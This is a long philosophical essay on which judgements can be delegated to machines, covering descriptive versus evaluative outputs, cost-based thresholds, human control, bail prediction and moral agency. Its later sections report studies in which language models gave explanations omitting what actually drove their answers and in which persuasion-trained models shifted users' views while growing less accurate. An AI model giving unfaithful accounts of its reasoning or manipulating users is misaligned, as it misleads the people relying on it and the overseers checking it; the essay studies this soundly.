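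The philosophers Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka accept that the outsider would fail but argue that the parts are separable. On their analysis, calling a distribution of goods "just" means calling it good because of certain features, without specifying which. The evaluation is a separate part of the meaning, but an outsider who does not know which features people consider good cannot tell which distributions they will call just.

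If "suspicious" works the same way, it means roughly that something about a person's behaviour counts against him. A camera trained to output the word then determines what that something is, which is the choice Robbins wants people to keep. If McDowell is right and the word has no separable descriptive and evaluative parts, the guard can still apply it herself after reading a neutral message. Robbins's division of labour therefore works on either view, because nobody has to translate "suspicious" into neutral terms.

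McDowell's argument makes it less likely that neutral labels can give the guard everything she needs. If the things people find suspicious have no neutral feature in common, engineers cannot list in advance all the labels that might matter. The guard may learn more from ten seconds of video than from the labels "loitering" and "solitary". A network that matched experienced guards in every new case would be some evidence against McDowell, though people who already shared the guards' outlook would have supplied its training labels.

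Other philosophers think the evaluation lies in how people use a thick term, not in its meaning. "Frugal" is usually a compliment, but it becomes a criticism of someone whose main job is hospitality. Use can also make a message evaluative when it contains no thick term. If the software sends messages only about people the guard is supposed to check, she will soon read the neutral-sounding "Standing alone by the door for twenty minutes" as an instruction to check the person described. Engineers therefore can't classify an output from its wording alone, and have to find out what its readers take it to mean.

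### Who decides what counts as loitering

"Loitering" is less neutral than Robbins's example suggests. In ordinary English it means hanging about without an obvious purpose, and some places treat it as an offence. A man who waits twenty minutes for his daughter is not loitering, but until she arrives he looks the same on camera as someone who is. The software has to estimate whether he has a reason to be there, or treat everyone who stands still as loitering. The strict guard and the lenient guard might easily disagree about him, so "loitering" probably belongs with the thick terms.

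The engineers could avoid the word and report only where the man is standing and for how long. But even this message reflects a purpose, and the choices behind it affect whom the guard notices. Somebody chose to use the cameras to measure how long people stay by the door rather than to find passengers who seem ill or lost. Somebody also chose a threshold of twenty minutes, which will flag people with nowhere else to go more often than commuters.

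*Making Intelligence* (2022) makes a similar argument about measurement in its examination of the ethical values in IQ tests and in the benchmarks researchers use to compare AI models. It draws on feminist philosophers of science, who reject the idea that science is free of values, partly because social scientists study things they can only describe in thick terms. But it holds that rejecting this idea is compatible with impartiality and a strong commitment to evidence. Likewise, the station's priorities explain why the camera records people at the door, but they don't change whether a particular man has been standing there for twenty minutes.

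### How a threshold depends on values

Values also affect whether the software reports something it has been told to look for. Suppose the camera looks for knives, a plainly descriptive category. The network outputs a number, and somebody has to decide how high that number must be before the guard sees the word "knife".

Let *p* be the probability that the man has a knife, *C*_false the cost of a false alarm and *C*_miss the cost of missing a real knife. For simplicity, suppose that correct results cost nothing. If the software flags him, the alarm is false with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*_false. If it does not flag him, the expected cost is *p* × *C*_miss. It should flag him when flagging costs less:

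(1 − *p*) × *C*_false < *p* × *C*_miss

Adding *p* × *C*_false to both sides gives *C*_false < *p* × (*C*_false + *C*_miss), and therefore

*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same rule and credits the explanation to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. Suppose *p* is 0.3. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the software flags the man. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the software does not flag him. The table adds a case in which a miss is three times as bad, a ratio used in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), and a case in which a false alarm is worse than a miss.

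| Costs | Threshold | A man with *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A miss costs four times as much as a false alarm | 0.2 | Flagged |
| A miss costs three times as much | 0.25 | Flagged |
| Both cost the same | 0.5 | Not flagged |
| A false alarm costs four times as much as a miss | 0.8 | Not flagged |

The man, the picture and the network are the same in every row, so whether the guard reads "knife" depends on how bad somebody thought it would be to search an innocent passenger. The formula also doesn't show who bears these costs. A false alarm mostly harms the passenger, while a miss mostly harms other people. A search that makes a man miss the last train home harms him more than the same search at noon. The rule can allow for this by using a different threshold in each case, but then somebody has to estimate the costs each time.

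Philosophers of science know this problem as inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953, and Heather Douglas again in 2000, that anyone who accepts a claim on incomplete evidence must consider how bad a mistake would be. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the argument to research on machine learning. In one scientific challenge, models predicted people's life outcomes poorly. If researchers wrongly concluded that such outcomes are hard to predict, governments might make less effective and less consistent decisions. If they wrongly concluded the opposite, governments might trust algorithms too much and harm the people they meant to help. Weighing these dangers takes a value judgement, even though the researchers only want to know how predictable lives are.

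So no output that depends on a threshold is entirely free of values, including the tumour example and probably the black bag. If "descriptive" meant "free of values", Robbins's rule would leave almost nothing to delegate to machines.

### Deciding in advance

The best reply is that people can make these choices beforehand and publish them. A station could announce that its software reports a knife whenever the probability exceeds 0.2, because the station considers a missed knife four times as bad as a needless search. Passengers who know nothing about neural networks could argue that it is only twice as bad. If they persuaded the station, it would raise the threshold to 1/3, and the man with *p* = 0.3 would not be stopped.

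This works only if the probabilities are accurate. In *Classifier Calibration*, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) call a program well calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the emails to which it gives a 70 per cent chance of being spam are spam. In a table of weather forecasts from 1920 that they reproduce, it rained on eight of the 15 occasions (53 per cent) when forecasters had put the chance of rain at between 40 and 49 per cent. Somebody who took an umbrella only when rain was more likely than not would have left it at home all 15 times, applying the right rule to slightly inaccurate probabilities. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that people with calibrated scores know how to move the threshold when the harm from each kind of error changes or the condition becomes more or less common.

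In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) argue that machines, including weapons, must never make moral decisions but may carry out decisions "premade by humans". A guided torpedo only carries out the decision the crew made when they fired it. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a particular kind of ship is a less clear case, and an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat is less clear still. They describe this as a spectrum with no definite boundary, on which experts have to judge how much freedom a machine has in interpreting its orders.

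Robbins's distinction helps explain why these cases differ. The crew specified the torpedo's target in descriptive terms. The order to the unmanned vessel contains a thick term, "threat", so its commanders have left part of the evaluation to the software. They could complete the decision by stating which movements, at what distance and after which warnings, make another ship a threat. Similarly, a bank that tells a program to refuse "unreliable" borrowers leaves part of the evaluation to the program, which it could avoid by setting a limit of 40 per cent of income instead.

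Van Diggelen and colleagues note that deciding in advance allows more time for moral reflection, but that people who decide early know less about the situation. They therefore recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and letting people adjust them at the time. For example, if the last train is cancelled one night, fifty passengers may stand by the station's door for twenty minutes, and a sensible published rule will produce fifty pointless messages. The guard should be able to suspend the rule for the evening.

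Passengers also learn much less from a published threshold for "suspicious" than from one for "knife". The station can search the man for a knife to check whether *p* was right. If the network gives him a 0.3 for "suspicious", the number mainly reflects how often annotators gave that label to similar clips. The station could publish a threshold of 0.2 for this score too, but passengers would still not know what behaviour it penalised. Robbins's fear of losing control over which facts ground an evaluation applies fully here.

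The distinction is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on how people have defined the output. An output is more descriptive the more completely people have specified, in terms others can check, what would make it correct. "Knife" with a published threshold is close to the descriptive end, and a learned label of "suspicious" is close to the evaluative end. "Loitering" could fall almost anywhere, depending on whether somebody has defined it. Smart Check's prediction was fairly descriptive, but the label "worth investigating" expressed a judgement by whoever chose the score at which an investigation should begin.

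## Four reasons against evaluative outputs, and the replies

Even if the difference between describing and evaluating is a matter of degree, people may have good reasons to keep machines near the descriptive end. Robbins gives four in *What machines shouldn’t do*:

- Nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates.
- Machines are not moral agents.
- Machines that evaluate could change people's values.
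- Machines cannot give the considerations that justify a judgement.

Only the reason about considerations depends directly on the opacity of machine learning. Each of the other three, if sound, counts against having a machine apply the label "suspicious" even when its output can be explained.

### Measuring how well a machine evaluates

Anyone can test a program that finds cats in pictures by looking at the pictures. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, calls such outputs verifiable. He includes moves in games, because the rules determine who has won and only the moves contribute to the result. In 2016 the program AlphaGo made a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that a human player had an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of making. The move looked strange until AlphaGo won the game. In a job interview, many things can affect the result, so a man who wears a suit and gets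 the job can't tell whether the suit helped.

Robbins thinks nobody can verify the output "good candidate". The person hired may do well, but she may have been a poor choice who was lucky. The company may also have turned down somebody better, and it never sees how the rejected candidates would have done, although it could find out more about that. Hiring committees also disagree about what makes a candidate good, which is a different kind of problem because more information would not settle what the company ought to value.

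Suppose a university uses a program to choose students, and counts a student as doing well if she passes her first year. The program accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 540 of them pass. The other 400 go elsewhere. If *b* is the number of rejected applicants who would have failed, the program was right about 540 + *b* people:

*accuracy* = (540 + *b*) / 1,000, where *b* is between 0 and 400.

The program's accuracy is between 54 per cent, if all the rejected applicants would have passed, and 94 per cent, if all of them would have failed. The university can truthfully advertise that 90 per cent of the students its program chose have passed, but that is no evidence that the program chooses well. If 900 of the 1,000 applicants were capable of passing, a lottery for the 600 places would also have produced about 540 passes.

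The university could narrow the range by admitting some of the rejected applicants at random. If it admits 40 of the 400 and 30 fail, the best estimate is that 300 of the 400 would have failed, which puts the accuracy at 84 per cent. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be from about 79 to 89 per cent. Thirty students would have a bad year because of the trial, though 10 others would get a place they deserved.

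Security agencies can't experiment so freely. In his dissertation, Robbins discusses a program that searches social media for people at risk of becoming radicalised. It might raise fewer false alarms than human analysts, but he thinks this is nearly impossible to confirm, especially before an agency starts using it. Once the agency intervenes with everyone the program flags, it can't learn what they would have done if left alone. A randomised trial would mean ignoring some of the flags, and few ministers would want to defend that after an attack.

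Trials don't help when people disagree about what counts as doing well. Academics argue about the h-index, which is the largest number *h* such that a researcher has published *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Some committees rely on it, while others would rather read a sample of the candidate's writing. Both kinds of committee could follow every candidate's career for thirty years and still disagree about who had been the best choice.

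Companies often avoid such disagreements by measuring success with something easy to count. Robbins (2023), in *Recommending Ourselves to Death*, describes a hiring program that counts as successful if the company hires the people the program recommends. The company bought the program to find good candidates, but "good" now means only that the company hired them. Similarly, if a man orders French fries after an app recommends them, his order doesn't show that they were good for him.

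All of this applies to people too. An admissions officer who accepts 600 applicants never learns how the other 400 would have done, and a committee has no outside standard for checking whether it was right about the h-index. So the argument about measurement is not by itself a reason to prefer a person to a machine. Robbins can reply that people can judge a committee by its criteria and reasons without waiting for results. But then the lack of measurement matters only because the machine's reasons are missing.

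Some tests also work without an agreed standard. An employer could submit the same 1,000 applications twice, changing only the applicant's name from a man's to a woman's. Unless gender matters for the job, one recommendation in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so if the program reverses its recommendation in 80 cases, at least 80 of its 2,000 recommendations are wrong. A program that passes this test may still make terrible recommendations, but the test is easier to run on a program than on a committee, whose members would remember the first batch.

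An evaluation can also fail because it rests on a bad description. In 2019, the company HireVue advertised that its video-interview software could measure empathy. Robbins cites research that found no sound scientific basis for reading inner feelings from facial expressions. An employer can reject software that cannot detect empathy without first deciding how much empathy a salesperson needs.

Robbins's objection is therefore narrower than it first appears. In a 2023 talk, also called *What machines shouldn’t do*, he asked for machines whose effectiveness people can prove "in principle". The university can prove how well a machine predicts exam results, but even with better technology, nobody can prove that a machine identifies the "best candidate" until somebody settles what "best" means.

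### Whether an evaluator must be a moral agent

Robbins argues that machines lack the moral agency required to evaluate. A moral agent can act for moral reasons and be held responsible. The argument takes up the dispute over robots with ethical reasoning skills, which philosophers call artificial moral agents.

One argument for building robots with moral competence is that robots will inevitably enter hospitals, homes and wars, where any action might harm someone. Robbins and van Wynsberghe reply that, by this reasoning, every phone and kettle needs moral competence too. They compare robots to a therapy dog in a care home. Its trainers make sure it is safe with the residents, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. A machine can also work in a morally serious setting without taking a moral role. For example, if software flags a possible terrorist camp in a satellite picture, an analyst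 who sees that it is a wedding ignores the flag.

They also deny that machines need morality to avoid hurting people. Lifts have sensors that keep the doors from closing on passengers, and lawnmowers have guards over their blades. If engineers only mean that a robot is safe, they should call it safe, because calling it "moral" encourages people to believe that it cares about them.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that safety is sometimes not enough. A triage robot with too little medicine has to weigh one patient's safety against another's. A robot designed only to do no harm would not pull a drowning person out of a river. If a patient refuses her pills, the safest course may be to insist, but she has a right to refuse. They point to EthEl, a program by Michael and Susan Anderson that weighs the harm of a missed dose against the patient's autonomy.

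To say what they are defending, they use four levels of machine described by James Moor:

| Level | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has effects that matter morally | A kettle that can burn someone's hand |
| 2 | Behaves safely or honestly because of how engineers built it | A cash machine that pays out the correct amount |
| 3 | Represents moral principles and applies them to new situations | EthEl |
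| 4 | Also has consciousness, intentions and free will | No existing machine |

Formosa and Ryan read van Wynsberghe and Robbins as wanting engineers to stop at level 2, but they defend level 3 for some purposes, mainly when there is no time to ask a person or asking would be inappropriate. They don't claim that such machines are conscious, and they leave laws and conventions to determine which people are accountable for the machines.

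The two sides disagree about a car that refuses to start for a driver who has been drinking, even if she is trying to escape a violent partner. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think the case shows that engineers cannot know beforehand what counts as immoral use. Formosa and Ryan think it shows why a car should be able to consider her situation. But a breath sensor detects only alcohol, so the car would have no information about the partner. A button that connects her to a human operator would help her sooner than moral reasoning without the relevant facts.

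Neither side needs to say that present machines are full moral agents. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that they cannot be, because moral agency requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, and they do not feel anything. Barrow (2022) summarises her case in *Moral Zombies*. Véliz thinks algorithms resemble moral zombies, which behave exactly like moral agents but have no feelings, so they would not be glad to have saved a life or sorry to have taken one. When a man asks someone to stop pressing on his foot, a person who knows what pain is can stop because it hurts him, while a moral zombie would only be following an instruction.

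Barrow objects that nobody can check from outside whether something is sentient, which makes sentience an awkward test when legal liability depends on the answer. Véliz anticipated this objection, arguing that nobody can prove that rocks aren't sentient either, so the burden of proof lies with those who claim that algorithms are. Barrow replies that algorithms affect the world far more than rocks do. A mistake about algorithms would therefore matter more, but their effect on the world doesn't make them more likely to be sentient.

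Even if Véliz is right, it doesn't follow that a machine's evaluation must be unsound. Imagine that Herbert, who has to choose between Abigail and April, finds an unsigned note under his door. It says that April suits the job better because the company needs new products and she has designed three that sold well. Whether this is good advice depends on the job and April's record, not on whether a colleague, a stranger or a chatbot wrote it. Good advice is still good even if, as Véliz might reply, a chatbot only reproduces what sentient people have learned about good and bad.

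But Herbert cannot ask anyone to defend what an unsigned note says. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) build an argument on this in *The Testimony Gap*, using the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion. For Brandom, someone who asserts something commits to defending it with reasons and acting consistently with it. If a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but is not about to grab his favourite toy and run, he has not grasped what he is saying. Sparrow and Flenady argue that a machine cannot really assert anything, because others can't hold it responsible for a claim. Its "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where people accept responsibility for them.

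If this is right, a machine that cannot assert "suspicious" cannot assert "black bag" either, so the argument gives Robbins no reason to ban evaluative outputs while allowing descriptive ones. The guard can take responsibility for "black bag" by looking at the screen, but she can take responsibility for "suspicious" only if she has reasons she can examine. So for most outputs, the machine's lack of moral agency matters only if those reasons are missing too.

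Some evaluations do something to a person as well as express a view of him. When a judge sentences a man, she condemns his act on behalf of a community, and he is entitled to have somebody take that decision seriously and stand behind it. A machine could recommend the same number of years for the same reasons, but nobody would have condemned him unless a judge made the recommendation her own. This objection holds for every machine that is not a moral agent, however well it reasons. It rules out far less than Robbins wants, because it does not apply to outputs that are not verdicts, such as a label on a guard's screen.

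### How machines could change what people value

Robbins also worries about how living with a machine's evaluations for years affects people. In hiring, this could happen gradually. A company trains a program on its past decisions, and the program gives lower scores to applicants with career gaps. Applicants find out and try to avoid them, for example by going back to work sooner after a birth. Recruiters see few gaps among the people the program recommends and begin to regard a gap as a warning sign. The company later retrains the program on those recruiters' choices.

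Robbins points out that many employers used to count gaps in employment against applicants and have since recognised that this favours men, who have historically taken little time off for newborns. A program trained on the old decisions keeps applying the old standard after people have found a reason to drop it. Companies may also change people's preferences on purpose. Robbins cites YouTube, which altered its recommendations to expand users' tastes and so hold their attention longer.

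Experiments show that AI systems can influence what people think. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favour one side. They argued for that side more often, and their answers in a survey afterwards also shifted towards it.

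Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this with two experiments on topics such as the death penalty, with a total of 2,582 participants. Participants' attitudes again shifted towards the assistant's position. Most did not notice that its suggestions were biased, and warning them about the bias did not prevent the shift. The same arguments had less effect when participants read them as a fixed text, so writing with the assistant seems to contribute to the shift.

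Moral advice can work the same way. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gave 767 Americans a version of the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person would save five. Participants first read advice from ChatGPT either for or against the sacrifice. Their judgements tended to follow the advice, yet 80 per cent said they would have made the same judgement without it.

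The largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. More than a third of the persuasive effect remained after a month.

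These experiments measure opinions, mostly within minutes of a single session. An opinion about one policy is easier to change than a standard that someone has applied for years. The researchers also gave the assistants their bias, and ordinary products may influence people less strongly or in several directions at once. So the evidence supports the part of Robbins's mechanism in which people adopt a machine's leaning without noticing. Nobody has yet shown that a hiring score changes what recruiters think makes a good employee, and finding out would take years.

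Human institutions such as schools, churches and advertisers also change people's values, often deliberately. Newspapers do it too when they choose what goes on the front page. Robbins compares them with the programs that select online news. On 26 July 2022, five months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the *New York Times* still had stories about the war on its front page, while Google News showed him none specifically about it. He doesn't claim that editors are always better judges, and mentions that the *Times* had spread unchecked claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction.

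But in 2004 the paper's editors published a critical review of that coverage. Readers knew whom to blame, and they could demand an explanation or buy a different newspaper. By contrast, if most large employers use the same few models to sort applications, somebody with an unusual career may get the same low score everywhere. A hundred human committees might include one that liked her application. The danger comes mainly from using the same few evaluators everywhere and giving people no way to argue with them. Governments could reduce it by keeping the market varied and giving people a right to challenge a score, as well as by banning evaluative outputs.

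Some changes in people's values would also be improvements. Formosa and Ryan mention another program by the Andersons, MedEthEx, which learned from experts' judgements about medical dilemmas. The Andersons say it produced a principle of medical ethics that the experts had followed but nobody had stated. Doctors can discuss the principle and reject it if they think it is wrong. A recruiter who changes her mind about career gaps because of a good argument has not lost control of her values, even if the argument came from a chatbot. The worry is that she might change her mind merely because she has grown used to seeing low scores.

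People may also get worse at judging if they stop doing it. Formosa and Ryan accept that this "moral deskilling" is a real danger where machines take over a lot of moral work, especially in the care of vulnerable people. But they think it would be perverse to refuse a better moral adviser just so that people can keep making worse choices. They also expect people to keep practising in their relationships and in deciding how to live. This is less reassuring for professional judgement, because that kind of practice doesn't teach a recruiter how to assess engineers.

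Restricting machines to descriptive outputs would not prevent any of this. The h-index has changed how academics publish and whom they hire, even though it is a plain count that two people with opposite ideas of good research can check. People change their behaviour because of the reward that somebody attaches to an output. If the station's managers judged the guard by how many people she moved away from the door, a description such as "standing alone by the door for twenty minutes" would soon change her idea of what a railway station is for.

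### Whether machines can give the reasons for a judgement

Robbins thinks people always need to know the considerations behind an evaluation, because those are what they need to assess. Someone whose friend advises her to quit her job, for example, will want to know why before she does it. Robbins doubts that tools for explaining opaque programs can supply these considerations. He compares such a tool to an outside committee that looks at the applications and the person hired, then guesses why the hiring committee chose her without ever speaking to it.

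Anyone can now ask a language model to compare Abigail and April and get a page of reasons in plain English. Robbins discusses generated text separately from evaluations such as "best candidate", and says that the considerations behind a text don't matter as long as it serves its purpose. But a recommendation with reasons is both generated text and an evaluation, and the considerations behind it matter very much to the candidate who loses.

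Many people find the reasons good. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to compare advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's answers to dilemmas in "The Ethicist", his *New York Times* advice column. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

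Such ratings show what convinces people, and fluent, agreeable prose may be part of that. Experts can also check the reasoning itself. For *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in moral philosophy what good reasoning about 1,000 situations should include or avoid. The test has over 23,000 such criteria. A model's results on mathematics, programming and science did not predict how well it met them. A company therefore has to test separately whether a model that writes excellent software also weighs applicants' interests well.

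Even good reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models short stories about two people, with details that weakly suggested one of them had done something wrong. They then swapped the details between the two people. The models sometimes named the person who fitted a stereotype both times, citing whichever details supported that answer. Their explanations did not mention the stereotype.

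Newer "reasoning" models write out their thinking before they answer, but what they write can leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When a model changed its answer to follow a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Newer models have since replaced both, and these percentages may not hold for them, but the same test works on any model whose reasoning people can read.

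Interpretability research tries to find out what happens inside a model without relying on what it writes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, traces how a small Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. The researchers got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the questions they tried. As of late 2026, researchers can often identify some of what drives an answer, but they have no complete account of how a large model reaches a judgement as complex as "April is the better candidate".

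People also misreport their reasons. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They secretly handed participants the photograph they had not chosen and asked them to explain their choice. Most participants did not notice the switch, and many explained a choice they had not made. If giving an evaluation required reporting one's reasoning accurately, few people could give one.

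How much this matters depends on how people use the reasons. If a chatbot writes that April has designed three successful products, Herbert can check her record, decide that the job requires this experience, and tell Abigail so. The justification is then his own, so it doesn't matter what went on inside the chatbot, just as it doesn't matter why someone wrote the unsigned note.

It matters a great deal across many decisions. Suppose a chatbot recommends a man for 80 of 100 jobs in a field where equally good men and women apply in equal numbers. For each job it gives a true and relevant reason, such as his experience in one case and his new ideas in another. Herbert could check all 100 reasons, find nothing wrong, and still discriminate by following the recommendations. He would discover this only by counting the men and women recommended, or by resubmitting the applications with the names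 changed. Stated reasons can help him justify a single choice, but they can't show that the choices were fair as a whole.

Another advantage of human reasons, drawn from Brandom's account of assertion, is that people can be held to them. Once Herbert has told Abigail that new ideas matter more than experience, his colleagues can ask him what changed if he prefers an experienced man next month. A chatbot may weigh the same two things differently in its next conversation, and its earlier answer doesn't bind it. An employer could fix this by writing down the criteria and checking every recommendation against them, but then the employer would have made the evaluation, as the bank managers did when they set a debt limit.

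### What better technology would change

If engineers one day build a model whose stated reasons always match what produced its answers, Robbins's complaint about missing considerations, the main objection to labels like "suspicious", would no longer apply. A guard could read that the software had flagged a man because he tried three locked doors, check the recording, and decide whether that was reason enough to speak to him. The case against that label therefore depends on present technology and on how much time the guard has to check.

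Other difficulties would remain. The university would still not know how the 400 applicants it turned away would have done unless it admitted some of them. "Best" would still have no definite meaning until somebody chose a standard. The man in court would still be entitled to a judge, unless the machine had become a moral agent, in which case people would have to ask what they owed it.

The danger to people's values would probably grow as the programs improved. Recruiters can learn to distrust a program that gives stupid scores, but they have little reason to resist one that is nearly always right and gives good explanations. If every employer used the same excellent program, it could still be wrong about something, as everyone once was about career gaps, and there might be nobody with enough practice in judging for themselves to notice.

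## Other rules for deciding what to delegate

Suppose a judge is deciding whether to release a man before trial, and a program estimates a 20 per cent chance that he will miss his court date. Robbins's rule allows this output because it is descriptive. Several other writers would still object, because they start from something other than the output, such as what the control is supposed to achieve, whether a prediction is a fair basis for locking somebody up, or what a judge owes the defendant.

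Their rules give different answers in four cases: this bail program, a program that marks possible tumours in scans, one that shortlists job applicants, and an agent that answers email.

### What people want control for

Most proposals for meaningful human control discuss who should exercise it and when. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, thinks they leave out why anyone wants it. She distinguishes five purposes: safety, responsibility, dignity, democratic consent and institutional stability. A parole board that uses a program to assess prisoners would have to arrange human control differently for each purpose.

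- To prevent mistakes, the board should put a person wherever tests show that she improves the results. She may only need to know the common ways in which the program fails.
- To have somebody who is responsible, the board can choose more freely. Davidovic accepts even an arbitrary choice, provided it is clear, but the person probably needs enough explanation to form a justified belief.
- To respect the prisoner's dignity, a person must make the final decision, whether or not she makes it more accurate.
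- To give the people affected a say, the board must tell prisoners enough for them to challenge their own assessments.
- To keep the public's trust, the board may need only the appearance of control.

These purposes can conflict. Adding a person can make a good program's results worse, so a board interested only in accuracy might leave her out, while one concerned with dignity would have to keep her. If the board promises only "human control", prisoners can't tell which purpose it has chosen.

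Two of the arrangements are easy to abuse. A company that assigns responsibility arbitrarily may create a moral crumple zone. Keeping a human for the appearance of control can be worse. Davidovic imagines a self-driving car that keeps a human back-up because pedestrians trust it more, even if the back-up makes it no safer. She leaves open whether this is a good reason. In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues report that observers blame a person more for an AI's mistake if that person could in theory have taken control. So the back-up driver would probably reassure pedestrians but also be blamed for a crash.

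Davidovic's scheme mainly helps people who have already decided to use a machine. It rules out a task only where no arrangement would serve the purpose, for example if a court wanted a person to make every final decision but had bought the program so that it wouldn't need a person.

### Machines with known limits

Robbins recommends using an opaque machine only inside an "envelope", which means that people know its training data, inputs, outputs, function and boundaries. In robotics, the word means the space that a robot can reach. Robbins's example is a program that checks X-ray pictures of luggage for weapons. Nobody knows how it recognises a gun, but its only inputs are X-ray pictures and its only outputs are "weapon" and "no weapon", so an airport can work out beforehand what will happen when it is wrong.

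People have to specify the function as carefully as the outputs. If somebody defined AlphaGo's function as preventing the opponent from winning, and AlphaGo could move things on the table, it could succeed by messing up the board.

Where people can't limit what goes into a machine, they have to make sure nothing harmful can come out. AlphaGo could receive pictures from security cameras all over the world and would still only produce a move in Go. A self-driving car also meets endless new situations, but its outputs can kill people. Robbins accepts that his rule would take Autopilot out of Tesla's cars. To envelop a driverless car fully, a country would have to put sensors in its roads and keep cyclists, pedestrians and human drivers off them. Floridi worries that people might rebuild the world to suit machines in this way. Robbins therefore wants people to examine the envelope a machine would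 need before they accept the machine, and to reject the machine if the envelope isn't worth it.

Robbins's rule fits specialised programs much better than today's general ones. He says it would exclude general AI, which in 2021 he thought was not even on the horizon. A language model that answers email accepts almost any text, and the same model may also write code and book flights. Read strictly, the rule would exclude most AI agents, but its allowance for harmless outputs would let an agent read anything as long as it could only save drafts. In 2018 an Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, mistook parts of a couple's conversation for commands and sent a recording to one of the husband's employees. The same mistake would have done no harm if the device had been unable to send messages.

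Because an envelope leaves open which functions are acceptable, a bail program with fixed inputs and a known error rate could pass.

### Deciding about people by predicting their future

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, would stop the bail program unless its developers could justify it. They object to predictive optimization, which they define as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then deciding about that person based on the prediction. A college does this if it uses machine learning to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the best predictions. Three other ways of choosing students don't fit the definition. Admitting everyone above a certain test score doesn't use machine learning. A model trained on admissions officers' past decisions imitates their judgement and predicts nothing. Ranking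 schools by how well their pupils later do, and admitting pupils from the best ones, involves no prediction about individuals.

To show what can go wrong, they invent a state called West Dakota that abolishes its minimum driving age. Anyone can get a licence if they pass a driving test and a model rates them as unlikely to crash. The state expects 10 per cent more teenagers to drive and 15 per cent fewer accidents among them. But neighbourhood and wealth predict accidents, so the model disadvantages poorer teenagers, and some families move house to get a better score. Accidents are rare, so the developers used speeding violations as a substitute, and the model works less well than they had hoped. Teenagers who pass start to think they are safe drivers and take more risks. Those who fail can appeal, but nobody can tell them what to challenge in the decision.

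Wang and colleagues list seven flaws of this kind and report at least partial evidence of each in all eight real systems they examined. In one of these systems, the company Optum looked for patients who needed extra care by predicting their healthcare costs, which are a poor measure of need among people who have trouble getting care. Bail illustrates another flaw, because the decision can change the outcome being predicted. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that a higher bail amount can itself make a defendant more likely to reoffend, so a court that responds to a high risk score by setting high bail may help make the prediction come true. This makes bail different from taking an umbrella, a decision that requires only a forecast and that defenders of prediction use as a comparison, because taking an umbrella doesn't affect the weather.

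A prediction can also be wrong for the place where a court uses it. Developers built the Public Safety Assessment, an American tool for such decisions, from 1.5 million cases in 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use the tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data. Suppose a score corresponds to a 20 per cent risk in the data but only a 2 per cent risk in one of these places. A judge there who detains everyone with that score expects to hold four harmless people for each dangerous one, but she actually holds 49.

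Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that a system avoids these flaws, much as Green wants agencies to justify algorithms before adopting them. In their 2023 draft, they called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", but in the abstract of the 2024 journal version they wrote that it fails "on its own terms". The later wording is easier to defend. They chose the eight systems because they were especially consequential. That sample is enough to show that the flaws are common and hard to remove, but not that every such system is illegitimate.

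A judge without the program still has to predict whether the man will come back. Wang and colleagues admit that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased. But they point out that simple numerical formulas, which people can work out by hand, have been about as accurate as machine learning across a range of tasks. With such a formula, a defendant could at least see what had counted against him. The judge would still have to decide what to do about the risk. If the man is likely to forget the date, a reminder might do more good than jailing him. The four critics returned to this gap between predicting and intervening with Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*.

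A medical program trained on doctors' labels can learn to find only what doctors already recognise. Wang and colleagues note that one trained on which patients later became ill might find more. But that program predicts an individual's future, so it would meet the definition if a hospital used it to choose treatments. Wang and colleagues' presumption would then count against it, even if it were the better program.

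### What a judge or doctor owes the person

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, would still want a judge to decide even if the bail program had none of these flaws and always reached the decision that the best judges would have reached.

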